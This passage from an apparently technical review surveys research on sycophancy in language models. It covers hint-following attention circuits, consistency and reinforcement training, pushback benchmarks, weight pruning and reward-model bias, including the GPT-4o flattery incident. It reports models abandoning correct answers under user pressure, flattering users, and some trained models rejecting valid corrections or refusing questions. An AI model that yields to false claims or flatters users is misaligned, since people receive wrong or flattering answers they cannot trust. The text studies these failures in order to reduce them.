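The researchers next asked whether training had removed the route by which hints reach the answer. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) had already traced much of that route to a few attention heads in the middle and later layers, which they call a circuit. "Reader" heads attend to the letter of the suggested option, and "writer" heads carry much of the hint's effect to the answer. In three models, resetting eight of these heads undid 69% to 92% of the switches caused by four kinds of hint, while resetting eight random heads undid at most 8%. The heads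 were present before the models were trained as assistants.

The test on the consistency-trained models had four steps:

1. Find a question that the trained model answers correctly alone but gets wrong when given a wrong hint.
2. Run the clean prompt and record what the circuit heads produce at the last token, where the answer begins.
3. Run the cued prompt again, replacing those heads' activations with the recorded ones.
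4. Check whether the correct answer returns, then repeat the test with random heads from the same layers.

Training did not close this route, since most of the remaining errors still depended on the same heads. Resetting the seven heads in Gemma or the three in Llama corrected 60% to 91% of these errors, depending on the model and method. Before training, it corrected 82% in Gemma and 65% in Llama. Resetting random heads corrected at most 12%.

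Most of these errors involved kinds of hint that were absent from training, on which the methods had less effect. On the trained hint alone, resetting the circuit still corrected 72% to 97% of errors, although some of these percentages are based on very few errors. The test also covers only the cases that training failed to fix.

The researchers copied attention weights from a trained model into the original, one block of layers at a time, to locate what training had changed. For ACT and attention matching, copying either of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced roughly half to three quarters of the improvement, while copying the layers after it reproduced at most 8%. These methods therefore seem to weaken what reaches the circuit. On Gemma, the reader heads' attention to the hint fell by about a fifth on the questions that training fixed, and barely fell on those where the hint still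 worked. This is only a correlation, and attention fell much less on average than predicted. RMCT also changes other kinds of weights, so copying attention weights could not locate its effect.

The circuit's mechanism helps explain why weakening it affects right and wrong hints alike. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied how persuasive passages change models' answers and identified one of the same Llama heads. They found that it copies whichever option it attends to, without evaluating the evidence for that option. Persuasive text works by redirecting the head's attention.

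In their earlier study, Gupta and colleagues also tried weakening the route directly by cutting a model's attention to the hint to a tenth of its normal strength. In Gemma, this removed 75% of the errors that wrong hints added and 76% of the accuracy that right hints added. In a smaller test on Llama, the figures were 85% and 60%.

Later training might reactivate a route that remains in place. After 125 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, every consistency-trained model followed wrong hints more often. For example, the rate for Llama trained with RMCT rose from 4% to 19%. But the original Llama's rate also rose, from 56% to 70%, and for most methods the increase was no larger than this general rise would explain.

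### Attempts to make BCT selective

If BCT suppresses right hints because its targets ignore the correct answer, better targets might solve the problem. Gupta and colleagues tried two kinds.

Bayes-BCT shifts the model's clean answers towards the suggestion, as if the hint were right with a chosen probability. At 0.8, the model that gave B a probability of 0.3 would get B as its target 84% of the time when the user suggested it. But the shift is the same whether or not B is correct, and only about 20% of the training hints were right. These targets could teach a model to rely on hints when it is unsure, but they contain no other information about which hints to trust.

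Gold-gated BCT uses the correct answers to choose its training targets. It keeps the model's clean answer if that is correct, replaces it with the hinted answer if only the hint is correct, and drops the question if both are wrong. All the remaining examples fit a simple rule, which is to keep a correct clean answer and otherwise follow the hint. A model that learned this rule would count as selective, since it would resist wrong hints on questions it answers correctly without them and follow right hints on questions it would otherwise get wrong.

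Two other versions changed how BCT was trained but not whether its targets took account of the hint. One placed the training hints at all four positions, following the original BCT recipe, which varied their position. The other, response-only BCT, computed the loss on the response but not the prompt, left out the ordinary instructions, and used a learning rate ten times higher. The table gives the results for Gemma, with the falls in percentage points averaged over all positions.

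| Version | Fall in harmful following | Fall in helpful following | Harmful following removed, hint first | Harmful following removed, hint last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 30 | 38 | 95% | 18% |
| Bayes-BCT (0.8) | 19 | 28 | 87% | 8% |
| Gold-gated BCT | 23 | 24 | 84% | 4% |
| Varied positions | 53 | 67 | 90% | 93% |
| Response-only BCT | 57 | 65 | 98% | 85% |

Neither new kind of target made BCT selective. They preserved more helpful following mainly by weakening the training as a whole. Gold-gated BCT came closest to being selective. In the comparison on the same questions, Gemma followed right hints 61% of the time and wrong ones 58% before this training, and 21% and 11% after it. On Llama, neither kind of target clearly reduced harmful following across the four positions.

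Varying the position of the training hints solved the problem with hints at the end of the prompt. On Llama, it turned a 21% increase in harmful following of these hints into a 55% reduction, although the reduction for hints at the start fell from 72% to 38%. The models also lost more of the benefit of correct hints because they now ignored hints in more places. Response-only BCT worked at the end of the prompt even though all its training hints came first, so dependence on position is not inevitable. The experiment doesn't show which of its three changes was responsible.

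Imitation may be part of the difficulty. In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on prompts in which a source contradicts the model's answer and the prompt states how often the source is right. The model should switch only if that figure exceeds its confidence in its own answer. It made the right decision 64% of the time before training and 84% after preference optimization, but only 50% after supervised imitation of the same targets. In one respect, this task was easier than handling a hint such as "I think the answer is B", which doesn't include the source's reliability.

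A model can also use its own knowledge to judge a suggestion. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) used preference optimization on debates between two models. Training Llama-3.1-8B only to resist persuasion reduced its acceptance of right corrections from 59% to 19%. Training it on a balanced mixture kept acceptance at 60% and raised resistance to wrong arguments from 27% to 62%. The balanced model tended to switch when it gave its own answer a low probability and the proposed one a high probability. However, this training needed reference answers to tell which side of each debate was right, a requirement that BCT was designed to avoid.

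## Pushback without evidence and pushback with evidence

The hints in the previous experiments came without support, so a model could evaluate them only with its existing knowledge. Users also challenge a model's answers, sometimes with evidence. Someone told that Canberra is the capital of Australia might reply "Are you sure?" or paste in a paragraph from an encyclopedia. A model should keep a well-founded answer when the user only questions it, but should change a wrong answer when the user's evidence shows why it is wrong.

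Early tests used only the bare question. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which the question changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. That figure combines changes for the better and for the worse. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) counted them separately, and *PARROT* (2025) notes that changes from wrong to right were more common there. Simple rebuttals produced the most changes from wrong to right, while rebuttals with citations produced the most from right to wrong.

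Even a bare challenge can carry information. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and users question 10% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. After a challenge, the probability that the answer was right is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4.

The model then has good reason to check its work, although the challenge doesn't include an alternative answer. In a test that challenges every answer, the challenge provides no information.

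### A test with two kinds of second message

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, built a test that scores how models respond to pushback with and without evidence separately. A model first answers a question on its own. If the answer is right, the next message applies pressure, and if it is wrong, the next message supplies a note that supports the correct answer. The paper illustrates pressure with a bare "are you sure?", but the message used to get its results also names a wrong answer, without giving any reason for it.

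The test produces two rates:

yielding rate = right answers that become wrong under pressure / all right first answers

updating rate = wrong answers that become right after the note / all wrong first answers

A good model has a low yielding rate and a high updating rate. The questions come from four datasets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PopQA (mostly obscure people, places and works), EX-FEVER (claims to judge true or false) and AQuA (algebra problems with five options). The notes are short factual passages or worked solutions, and each appears both as a reference note and as something the user thinks. The table shows averages over the four datasets, measured before any training.

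| Model | Yielding | Updating, reference note | Updating, user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Every note supports the right answer, and every pressure message supports a wrong one. A model could therefore get a perfect score by accepting all notes and ignoring all pressure. The test measures whether a model responds to evidence, but not whether it can tell good evidence from bad.

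### What training against pressure did

Ma and colleagues then trained the models with direct preference optimization. Anti-pressure training rewarded keeping a right answer when the user pushed back. Joint training added examples that rewarded correcting a wrong answer after reading a note. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1 in percentage points. The updating columns list the change for reference notes first, then for the user's claims.

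| Dataset | Anti-pressure: yielding | Anti-pressure: updating | Joint: yielding | Joint: updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1, −3.0 | −20.8 | +11.9, +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6, +11.3 | −46.9 | +13.5, +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7, −48.9 | −26.4 | +0.9, +9.7 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3, −53.2 | +11.1 | +7.3, −0.2 |

On PopQA, anti-pressure training made Llama-3.1 yield less to pushback without evidence and update more in response to evidence, but on EX-FEVER it reduced useful updating more than harmful yielding. Part of this contrast may be due to the question format. EX-FEVER has only two possible answers, so a model that always reversed its answer after the second message would score 100% on both rates. Llama-3.1 came close to this before training, with a yielding rate of 91% and an updating rate of 80%. Some of the drop in updating may therefore have occurred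 because the model reversed less often in general, rather than because it became worse at using evidence. On PopQA, the model must also find the right answer in the note after abandoning its first one. The two-answer format can't explain the losses on AQuA, however.

Anti-pressure training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in nine of those 12, updating got worse in at least one version. This count includes very small losses. The TruthfulQA test has only 120 questions, so the three-point drop in the table amounts to about two answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone gave a similar result, with losses in nine of the 13 cases where yielding fell.

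Joint training recovered much of the updating. It reduced yielding and improved both kinds of updating in nine of the 16 combinations, and produced mixed results in the other seven. Three of those seven involved Qwen3, which rarely yielded to begin with and usually yielded more after either anti-pressure or joint training. The trade-off is therefore common but not inevitable, as PopQA and most of the joint results show.

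### Who makes the claim and who reads the answer

Shapira and colleagues explain such trade-offs by treating factual sycophancy as part of in-context updating, the general process by which a model revises its answers using information in its prompt. They attribute little of this sycophancy to seeking the user's approval.

One study took questions that four commercial models (two from the GPT-5.6 family and two from the Claude 5 family) had answered correctly, and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option. The models changed their answers far more often when the endorsement came from an expert, a textbook, agreeing sources or a lookup tool than when it came from the user. When a user reported what a lookup tool had returned, most models' answers shifted nearly as much as when the tool supplied the answer directly. In another test, the user and a more credible source backed different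 wrong options, and models that changed their answer usually chose the source's option.

As described earlier, these models follow a source more often when its stated accuracy is higher, but this tendency may be much weaker in smaller models. In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B problems in which Bayes' rule determines exactly how much a user's testimony should count. The model changed its answer 60% of the time when a reliable user disagreed with it, and 54% when the user was described as no better than chance.

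To test the role of approval, Shapira and colleagues told the four larger models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. Separate checks confirmed that the models understood who would read the answer and could use that information when it mattered.

This is evidence against the idea that models agree in order to please whoever is reading. It is weaker evidence against a habit of agreeing learned in training, since a model with that habit might keep agreeing with users even when none was watching. Both versions of the prompt stated that only factual correctness counted, which could have reduced approval-seeking in both.

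Models that defer less to users also tend to defer less to credible sources, as the earlier comparison of Claude Opus 5 with Claude Sonnet 5 suggested. This could be because they are more confident in their answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore also compared each model with and without measures against sycophancy. These were system prompts that mentioned only the user and, for two open models, changes to internal activations. With these measures, models adopted fewer suggestions from credible sources as well as from users, and the correlation between the two drops was 0.87 for the four commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones. The adoption rates combine right and wrong suggestions, so they don't measure how much of the lost adoption would have been useful.

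### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

A further experiment separated right suggestions from wrong ones. Shapira and colleagues looked for individual weights that support sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, in four steps:

1. Collect 512 cases in which the model gives in to a user's wrong suggestion or unsupported doubt.
2. For each weight *w*, estimate how much less likely those responses would become if the weight were zero. With ℓ as the loss on the responses, the estimate is −*w* · ∂ℓ/∂*w*, averaged over the cases.
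3. Protect the weights that matter most for ordinary factual answers and instructions.
4. Set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, about one in ten million.

On new questions with the same kinds of user statement, Llama abandoned 38% of its right answers, down from 57%, and Qwen abandoned 29%, down from 51%. Scores on most general tasks changed little. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size barely affected sycophancy, so the choice of weights mattered.

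The next table shows how far a suggestion moved each model towards the suggested answer, before and after pruning. The unit is log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability to the total probability of all the others.

| Suggestion | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| User, wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| User, right answer | 5.91 → 2.95 | 19.06 → 13.29 |
| Reliable source, wrong answer | 6.49 → 3.88 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
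| Reliable source, right answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

For example, if Llama gave the correct answer a probability of 10%, a user's correct suggestion would raise it to about 98% before pruning and 68% afterwards. The researchers chose which weights to prune without using correct suggestions or claims from other sources, but pruning reduced the influence of both. Correct suggestions lost a larger share of their influence than wrong ones in Llama and a smaller share in Qwen, where they still lost 25% to 30%.

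Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. The new set shared 39% of its weights with the original set in Llama and 30% in Qwen. Selections based on fresh samples of sycophantic answers shared 85% and 70% with one another. A selection based on plain factual recall shared only about 1% with the original. The two behaviors therefore rely on some of the same weights, but the overlap is incomplete, so there may also be a mechanism specific to users.

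Ma and colleagues found a similar overlap in their four models. Of the 50 neurons most involved in yielding, 38% to 90% were also among the 50 most involved in updating, depending on the model and dataset. They measured both effects against a conversation with no second message, so some of this overlap may come from how the models respond to any second message.

### What approval-seeking still explains

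The more common view is that models learn to seek approval because human raters prefer agreeable responses. Some of Shapira and colleagues' results fit this view better than theirs. Models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, though neither had credentials. Users' wishes also changed answers, though a wish is not evidence. When users said something like "I really want the answer to be B", Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 74% of its correct answers, compared with 51% when users said what they believed. For Llama, both figures were about 57%.

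Something other than approval-seeking could explain the effect of wishes. Pruning reduced this effect too, so the same weights may respond to any option that a user mentions favorably. That would fit the attention heads described earlier, which copy whichever option they attend to. But such copying also fits poorly with the idea that models weigh evidence.

Pruning did not consistently reduce flattery. On average, Llama's feedback on users' work was about as positive as before, and Qwen's became slightly more positive. A general habit of updating may therefore explain why models accept false claims, but not why they overpraise a poem.

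In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Before any instruction training, the models abandoned right answers under pushback 59% to 78% of the time, and supervised fine-tuning lowered this rate in all three. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. So preference training can't be the main reason these models yield on factual questions.

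Social sycophancy, such as taking the user's side in a personal dispute, followed a different course, rising by 27 to 35 points between the base model and the end of supervised fine-tuning. Approval-seeking could have entered at that stage if the people or models that wrote the fine-tuning responses had themselves learned to please users. Commercial models may also differ because their developers use different data and preference training.

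### Rewarding accepted corrections

Some benchmarks give credit for accepting valid corrections as well as for resisting pressure. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) measures correction selectivity, the ability to accept right suggestions while resisting wrong ones. It has 600 multiple-choice items in eight subject areas and applies three kinds of pressure: doubt, an appeal to authority and an explicit wrong suggestion. Sinha tested seven assistants and found that willingness to update did not by itself make a model selective. For example, a model that accepted 90% of right suggestions and 80% of wrong ones would be more willing to update, but less selective, than one that accepted 60% and 10%.

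A single score that combines firmness and correction can hide the fact that a model rejects many valid corrections. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) compared three training methods on medical questions. Models trained with the method that made them firmest accepted only 60% of valid corrections, yet they had the best overall score, 90%. Models given the balanced persuasion training described earlier accepted 78% and scored 68% overall, while those trained with a third method accepted 98% and scored 36%. The trained models usually started with the right diagnosis, so the overall score depended mostly on keeping it.

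Yang and Yeung found an even larger loss when they trained Qwen2.5-7B only to resist pressure. Its success at resisting rose from 28% to 100%, but its success at updating on evidence fell from 88% to 1%. They then tried a method that requires no training. They had the model also read a copy of the prompt with the pressure removed and the evidence left in, then replaced the internal representation of the answer it formed under pressure with the one it formed from the copy. With this method, the model succeeded at both tasks every time on their controlled problems. On ordinary questions, three models stopped yielding to pressure entirely and accepted 68–87% of reliable corrections, up from 57–73%.

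The same idea could apply to consistency training, although Yang and Yeung did not test it there. A clean prompt that keeps the encyclopedia paragraph and drops only "Are you sure?" would give the model a target that already takes the evidence into account. The developer would have to separate the evidence from the pressure, which is difficult when a single sentence contains both. If a user writes "I'm a pharmacist, and I'm certain that dose is wrong", deleting the sentence removes both the pressure and a good reason to check the dose.

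## Reinforcement learning on hints that are right half the time

A developer who can't separate the evidence in a message from the pressure can leave the message unchanged and change how much reward the model gets for following it. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with epistemic independence training (EIT). Every training prompt contains a hint that is right half the time, and reinforcement learning rewards correct answers. Following the hint then works no better than guessing, so a model that can solve the question gets more reward by solving it. Unlike BCT, EIT needs correct answers but not clean prompts.

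A separate experiment supports the idea that a hint's reliability in training affects how much a model relies on it. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) describes Qwen3 models trained on multiple-choice questions with an annotation beside one option. The more often the annotation marked the correct option in training, the more often the models later followed misleading annotations.

### The data and the reward

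Wang and colleagues took 4,637 questions on mathematics, physics, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and reduced each to one correct and one incorrect option. They followed the options with a claim about majority opinion, such as "90% of people believe option B is better", in one of 24 wordings. Half the claims favoured the correct option.

A hint that is right half the time carries no information here only because there are two options. With ten options, it would be five times as accurate as a random guess, so a model would benefit from using it.

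The reward has three parts. A correct answer earns 1 point, a response in the required format earns 0.1, and the third part depends on the hint. When the hint is wrong, resisting it earns 0.5 and following it loses 0.5. When the hint is right, rejecting it loses 0.3 and agreeing with it earns nothing extra. The totals below leave out the format points.

| Model's answer | Hint is right | Hint is wrong |
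|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Incorrect | −0.3 | −0.5 |

Suppose the question is whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the hint names each city half the time. The expected rewards of three strategies are

follow the hint: 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25

oppose the hint: 0.5 × (−0.3) + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.60

ignore the hint: 1.65*a* − 0.4,

where *a* is the probability that the model answers correctly by itself. A model that is right 80% of the time earns 0.92 by ignoring the hint, more than it would get from either of the other strategies. But a model that can only guess earns 0.425 by ignoring the hint and 0.60 by opposing it.

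With the rewards Wang and colleagues use, the best policy ignores the hint only when the model is fairly sure of its answer, although they write that it must ignore the hint entirely. The model should choose the hinted option only if it gives that option a probability above about 61%, so when it is nearly undecided, it should go against the hint. If the reward counted only accuracy, following and opposing the hint would each earn 0.5, and the threshold would be 50%.

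This slant may matter more than the balanced data. When Wang and colleagues kept the accuracy reward and dropped the other two parts, the trained model was indistinguishable from the untrained one. Removing only the part that depends on the hint also eliminated most of the improvement. The hint was just as useless for finding the correct answer in these runs, so in this experiment its uselessness alone did not make the model stop following it.

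### What Qwen3-4B learned

The main tests used 432 questions from other subjects, including biology and economics. Wang and colleagues measured stability, the share of answers that stay the same when a hint is added. They also trained a version using only wrong hints.

| Training | Stability, wrong majority claim | Stability, right majority claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 90.4% |
| Wrong hints only | 84.2% | 71.2% |
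| EIT | 80.0% | 89.7% |

If every hint is wrong, a model can get the highest reward on every question by choosing the option the hint doesn't name. Training on such hints made the model more stable when the majority was wrong, but also made it abandon good answers when the majority was right. EIT achieved most of the gain in stability without making the model abandon good answers.

EIT also raised accuracy from 77.0% to 84.4% without a hint, and from 70.1% to 83.3% with a wrong one. With two options, every changed answer moves either from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and stability counts both the same way. If every response chose one of the options, wrong hints changed about 22% of the untrained model's answers from right to wrong and 15% from wrong to right. After EIT, these figures were about 11% and 9%. The changes from wrong to right can't come from following the hint, because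 the hint favoured the wrong answer. Some of the remaining instability may therefore be chance variation between responses, which asking the same question twice without a hint would measure.

Correct claims still helped the trained model, raising its accuracy from 84.4% to 91.9%. In a separate test, correct claims from authorities raised it from 76.7% to 89.3%, a larger gain than before training. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that the model has not become too sceptical. It is also evidence that the model is not independent by their definition, which requires the same distribution of answers whatever the hint. The remaining dependence on hints helps users whose source is reliable. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, consistency training reduced the influence of correct and incorrect hints about equally. Using training targets that took account of the correct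 answer mostly just weakened the effect of training.

Resistance transferred only partly to other kinds of cue. Stability under wrong claims from authorities rose modestly, from 68.5% to 72.9%, though authority may be the more important cue. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) tested four models in five languages. The models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one 41.1% of the time when the prompt attributed the wrong answer to an expert, compared with 12.5% when the prompt attributed it to a majority.

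The largest reported gain was for irrelevant personal details, such as a liking for Italian food, where the lowest stability figure rose from 40.6% to 79.7%. However, the paper gives almost identical figures for the untrained model on the validation and test questions, although the two sets cover different subjects. One set of results may be a copying error, so the size of this gain is uncertain.

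EIT did not stop option order from influencing the model's answers. The untrained model was right 93.2% of the time when the correct option came first and 47.7% when it came second. After training, the figures were 90.4% and 40.9%. BCT also failed to correct this bias on GPT-3.5. EIT's reward specifically penalizes following a wrong majority claim, but it has no specific penalty for preferring the first option.

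Wang and colleagues also compared the written reasoning of EIT with that of a model fine-tuned to imitate good responses to the same kind of prompts. In one example, the imitating model writes that it should not let popular opinion influence it, does no calculation, and chooses 100 as the smallest perfect square with three different prime factors, when the correct answer is 900. Such declarations appeared in 89% of its sampled responses and 72% of EIT's, while explicit checking appeared in only 12% of its responses and 91% of EIT's. EIT also acknowledged a conflicting hint and gave reasons for rejecting it in 78% of its responses. It therefore avoids one drawback of BCT, whose targets never mention the hint. These figures come from a small sample of about 50 responses per method.

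### IRM and GroupDRO on a language model

The same study tried two methods that learn from differences between environments, treating prompts with hints as one environment and prompts without hints as another. One was IRM, and the other was GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020. GroupDRO divides the training data into groups and solves

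minimize max₉ *R*ᵍ(θ) over θ,

where *R*ᵍ(θ) is the average loss in group *g* for a model with parameters θ, and the maximum is over the groups. If the loss is 0.2 on prompts without hints and 0.6 on prompts with them, training concentrates on the second group until its loss is no longer the highest.

| Training | Stability, wrong majority claim | Stability, wrong authority claim | Accuracy without a hint |
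|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 68.5% | 77.0% |
| GroupDRO | 74.0% | 72.3% | 81.9% |
| IRM | 76.2% | 74.7% | 82.3% |
| EIT | 80.0% | 72.9% | 84.4% |

EIT leads on majority claims and IRM on authority claims, but 432 questions are too few to establish most of these differences. The standard error of a score of 80% is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 432) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points. For the difference between two such scores, treated as independent, it is about 2.8 points, which gives a 95% margin of roughly 5.5 points. EIT's lead of 3.8 points over IRM is within that margin, as is IRM's lead of 1.8 points on authority claims. EIT's lead of 6.0 points over GroupDRO is just outside it. Because every method answered the same questions, an analysis of individual answers could be more precise.

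Results also vary between training runs. Three runs of EIT with different random seeds averaged 78.2% on majority claims, and none reached 80.0%. With that average, EIT's leads shrink to 2.0 and 4.2 points, and neither is reliable. The results support the conclusion that all three methods made the model more stable under wrong majority claims, since the gains over the untrained model were 10 to 16 points, but they don't establish which method is best.

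This experiment is also a weak test of what IRM is for. If the hints were right half the time, as in EIT, they had no relation to the answer, so IRM had no unstable correlation to detect. A stronger test would make the hints more reliable in one environment than in another.

Wang and colleagues say an advantage of EIT is that it needs no environment labels. This advantage is small when a program inserts the hints, because the program can record which prompts contain one. EIT also needs labels that are harder to get, because its reward depends on whether each hint is right.

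### Learning when to accept a hint

A model that ignores all hints can't benefit from a reliable adviser, but one that always follows them does no better than guessing on two-option questions when its adviser is right half the time. To do well with both advisers, a model needs some way to tell them apart.

One option is to let the model judge the suggestion by what it already knows. This is how the persuasion-balanced training of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, described earlier, appears to work. They built its training data from debates between two small models about trivia questions. Their prompts told a model to persuade by logic, emotion or credibility on some turns, and to be receptive or resistant on others. Each instruction produced a different reply, so every debate branched into a tree. The score of a reply *y* was

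*s*(*y*) = correct(*y*) + the sum of *s* over the replies that directly follow *y*,

where correct(*y*) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. A reply that says only "I disagree" scores 0 for its own content, but it scores 2 in total if two later replies reach the right answer because of it.

The researchers then trained the model to favour the higher-scoring of two replies to the same message. They balanced cases where that reply held firm with cases where it gave way. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B, which learned from these debates although much smaller models had produced them.

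| Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training only to resist did not improve resistance on this test, and its results varied widely between runs. On another test, some of the resulting models refused to answer questions. Balanced training also kept the model's accuracy on trivia questions at about 73% after an "Are you sure?" challenge, whereas the original model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%.

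The balanced model's reliance on its own probabilities limits this approach. In an analysis of the 8-billion-parameter version, the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and the proposed one predicted about 96% of its decisions to switch or stay. Once the analysis included these probabilities, neither the correctness of the proposed answer nor the confidence expressed in the debate had a significant effect. The model therefore accepts corrections it already finds plausible. This is useful when the model has the relevant knowledge but failed to use it, and much less useful when an expert tells it something it has no basis for judging.

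*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow et al., 2026) applies the same principle to added context. It divides its training pairs equally among four conditions: no added context, misleading context, correct context and irrelevant context. The trained models abandoned right answers less often after misleading context and kept their accuracy in the other three conditions.

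### Putting reliability into the training data

Training examples that balance firmness and acceptance also need to show which sources deserve acceptance. Yang and Yeung demonstrated this in *Resist, Update, Reject* with Qwen2.5-7B. Some training pairs rewarded the model for resisting bare pressure and others for updating on testimony, but none of the preferences depended on the source's reliability. They varied the weight on the testimony pairs and tested three abilities. The last row shows a model trained on the data described below.

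| Training | Resists bare pressure | Updates on a reliable source | Rejects a source no better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 67% | 52% |
| Weight 0 | 68% | 0% | 85% |
| Weight 0.5 | 56% | 54% | 30% |
| Weight 2 | 31% | 97% | 0% |
| Data with stated reliability | about 74% | 100% | 100% |

Raising the weight made the model accept reliable and useless sources alike. No setting preserved the untrained model's partial ability to distinguish them. In a small controlled experiment, *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) similarly found that rewarding a toy model for following hints also increased its trust in a source that carried no information.

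Yang and Yeung's solution was the training data described earlier, in which the model should switch only if the source's stated reliability exceeds its confidence in its own answer. This threshold follows from Bayes' rule. If the model gives its answer a probability *p*, and a source that is right with probability *r* supports the only other option, the probability that the source's answer is correct is

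*r*(1 − *p*) / [*r*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *r*)*p*],

which exceeds one half exactly when *r* is greater than *p*. A model that is 70% sure should therefore switch when a source with 75% reliability disagrees, but a model that is 80% sure should not. Because the same reliability requires different responses on different questions, the model can't succeed by learning a fixed list of figures to trust.

After preference optimization on these data, the model needed a more reliable source to change its answer when that answer was better supported, although its threshold was about 0.1 too high. It also learned to give a source's stated accuracy more weight than its prestige. When a senior expert's stated accuracy was 50%, the trained model kept its answer 85% of the time, compared with 44% before training. The skill carried over from decimals to percentages, but largely failed when the prompt described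 a source as having been right in "about 3 of 4" comparable cases.

Relying on the stated accuracy is also a weakness, because a source can lie about it. Yang and Yeung tested this by including an independent audit of the source's accuracy, followed by a conflicting claim from the source. The trained model followed the audit only 25% of the time, down from 46% before training. Yang and Yeung suggest that training on such conflicts might fix this, but they did not test it.

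Yang and Yeung's earlier method, from *Resist and Update*, handled a related conflict better. It uses a second copy of the prompt without the pressure, which requires an extra pass through the model. When a label such as "reliable" contradicted a description of the source's record, the model usually followed the record, resisting in 90% of the cases where it should and updating in 96% of the cases where it should. In a test with 50 cases, a trained module that needs no second copy updated successfully 97% of the time but resisted pressure only 73% of the time.

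Both methods depend on a description of how reliable the source is, which users rarely provide. For example, a pharmacist who questions a dose doesn't add that they are right in 95% of such cases. To train a model on such messages, a developer would need records of how often similar sources had been right, or correct answers to calculate this from.

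## Reward models that ignore length, style and agreement

The rewards in the previous section's experiments depended on knowing the correct answers. Most requests have no answer key, so developers often use scores from a reward model trained on human preferences. Because a bias in those scores passes to the language model, some researchers apply invariance training to the reward model itself.

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of response *y* to prompt *x*, then

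P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

A lead of one point means a rater should prefer *y*₁ about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The data don't include the raters' reasons, so any feature that is more common among preferred responses can raise the score.

### What raters reward

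Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) reports that agreement with the user is one such feature. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites further evidence that people overestimate how factual assertive responses are, and that preference models favour longer responses.

The size of these biases depends on the data. In the comparisons examined by *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that raters often rewarded validation in two well-known datasets but often penalized it in a third. It also points out that accurate ratings can mislead a reward model. If users are usually right, raters have good reason to prefer responses that agree with the user, but the reward model may learn that agreement is good in itself.

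A bias of this kind affected ChatGPT users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main models. The new version flattered users, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

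Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model, but the trial relied partly on the same kind of approval as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to revealing the problem. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. It published no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

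### How training magnifies a preference for agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when optimizing a reward makes a model more sycophantic. They analysed an idealized form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(β*r*), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here *r* is the response's reward, and a larger β means stronger optimization.

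Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time, and every response that does so scores one point more than every response that corrects the user. With β = 1, the rate of agreement becomes

0.2e / (0.2e + 0.8) ≈ 0.40.

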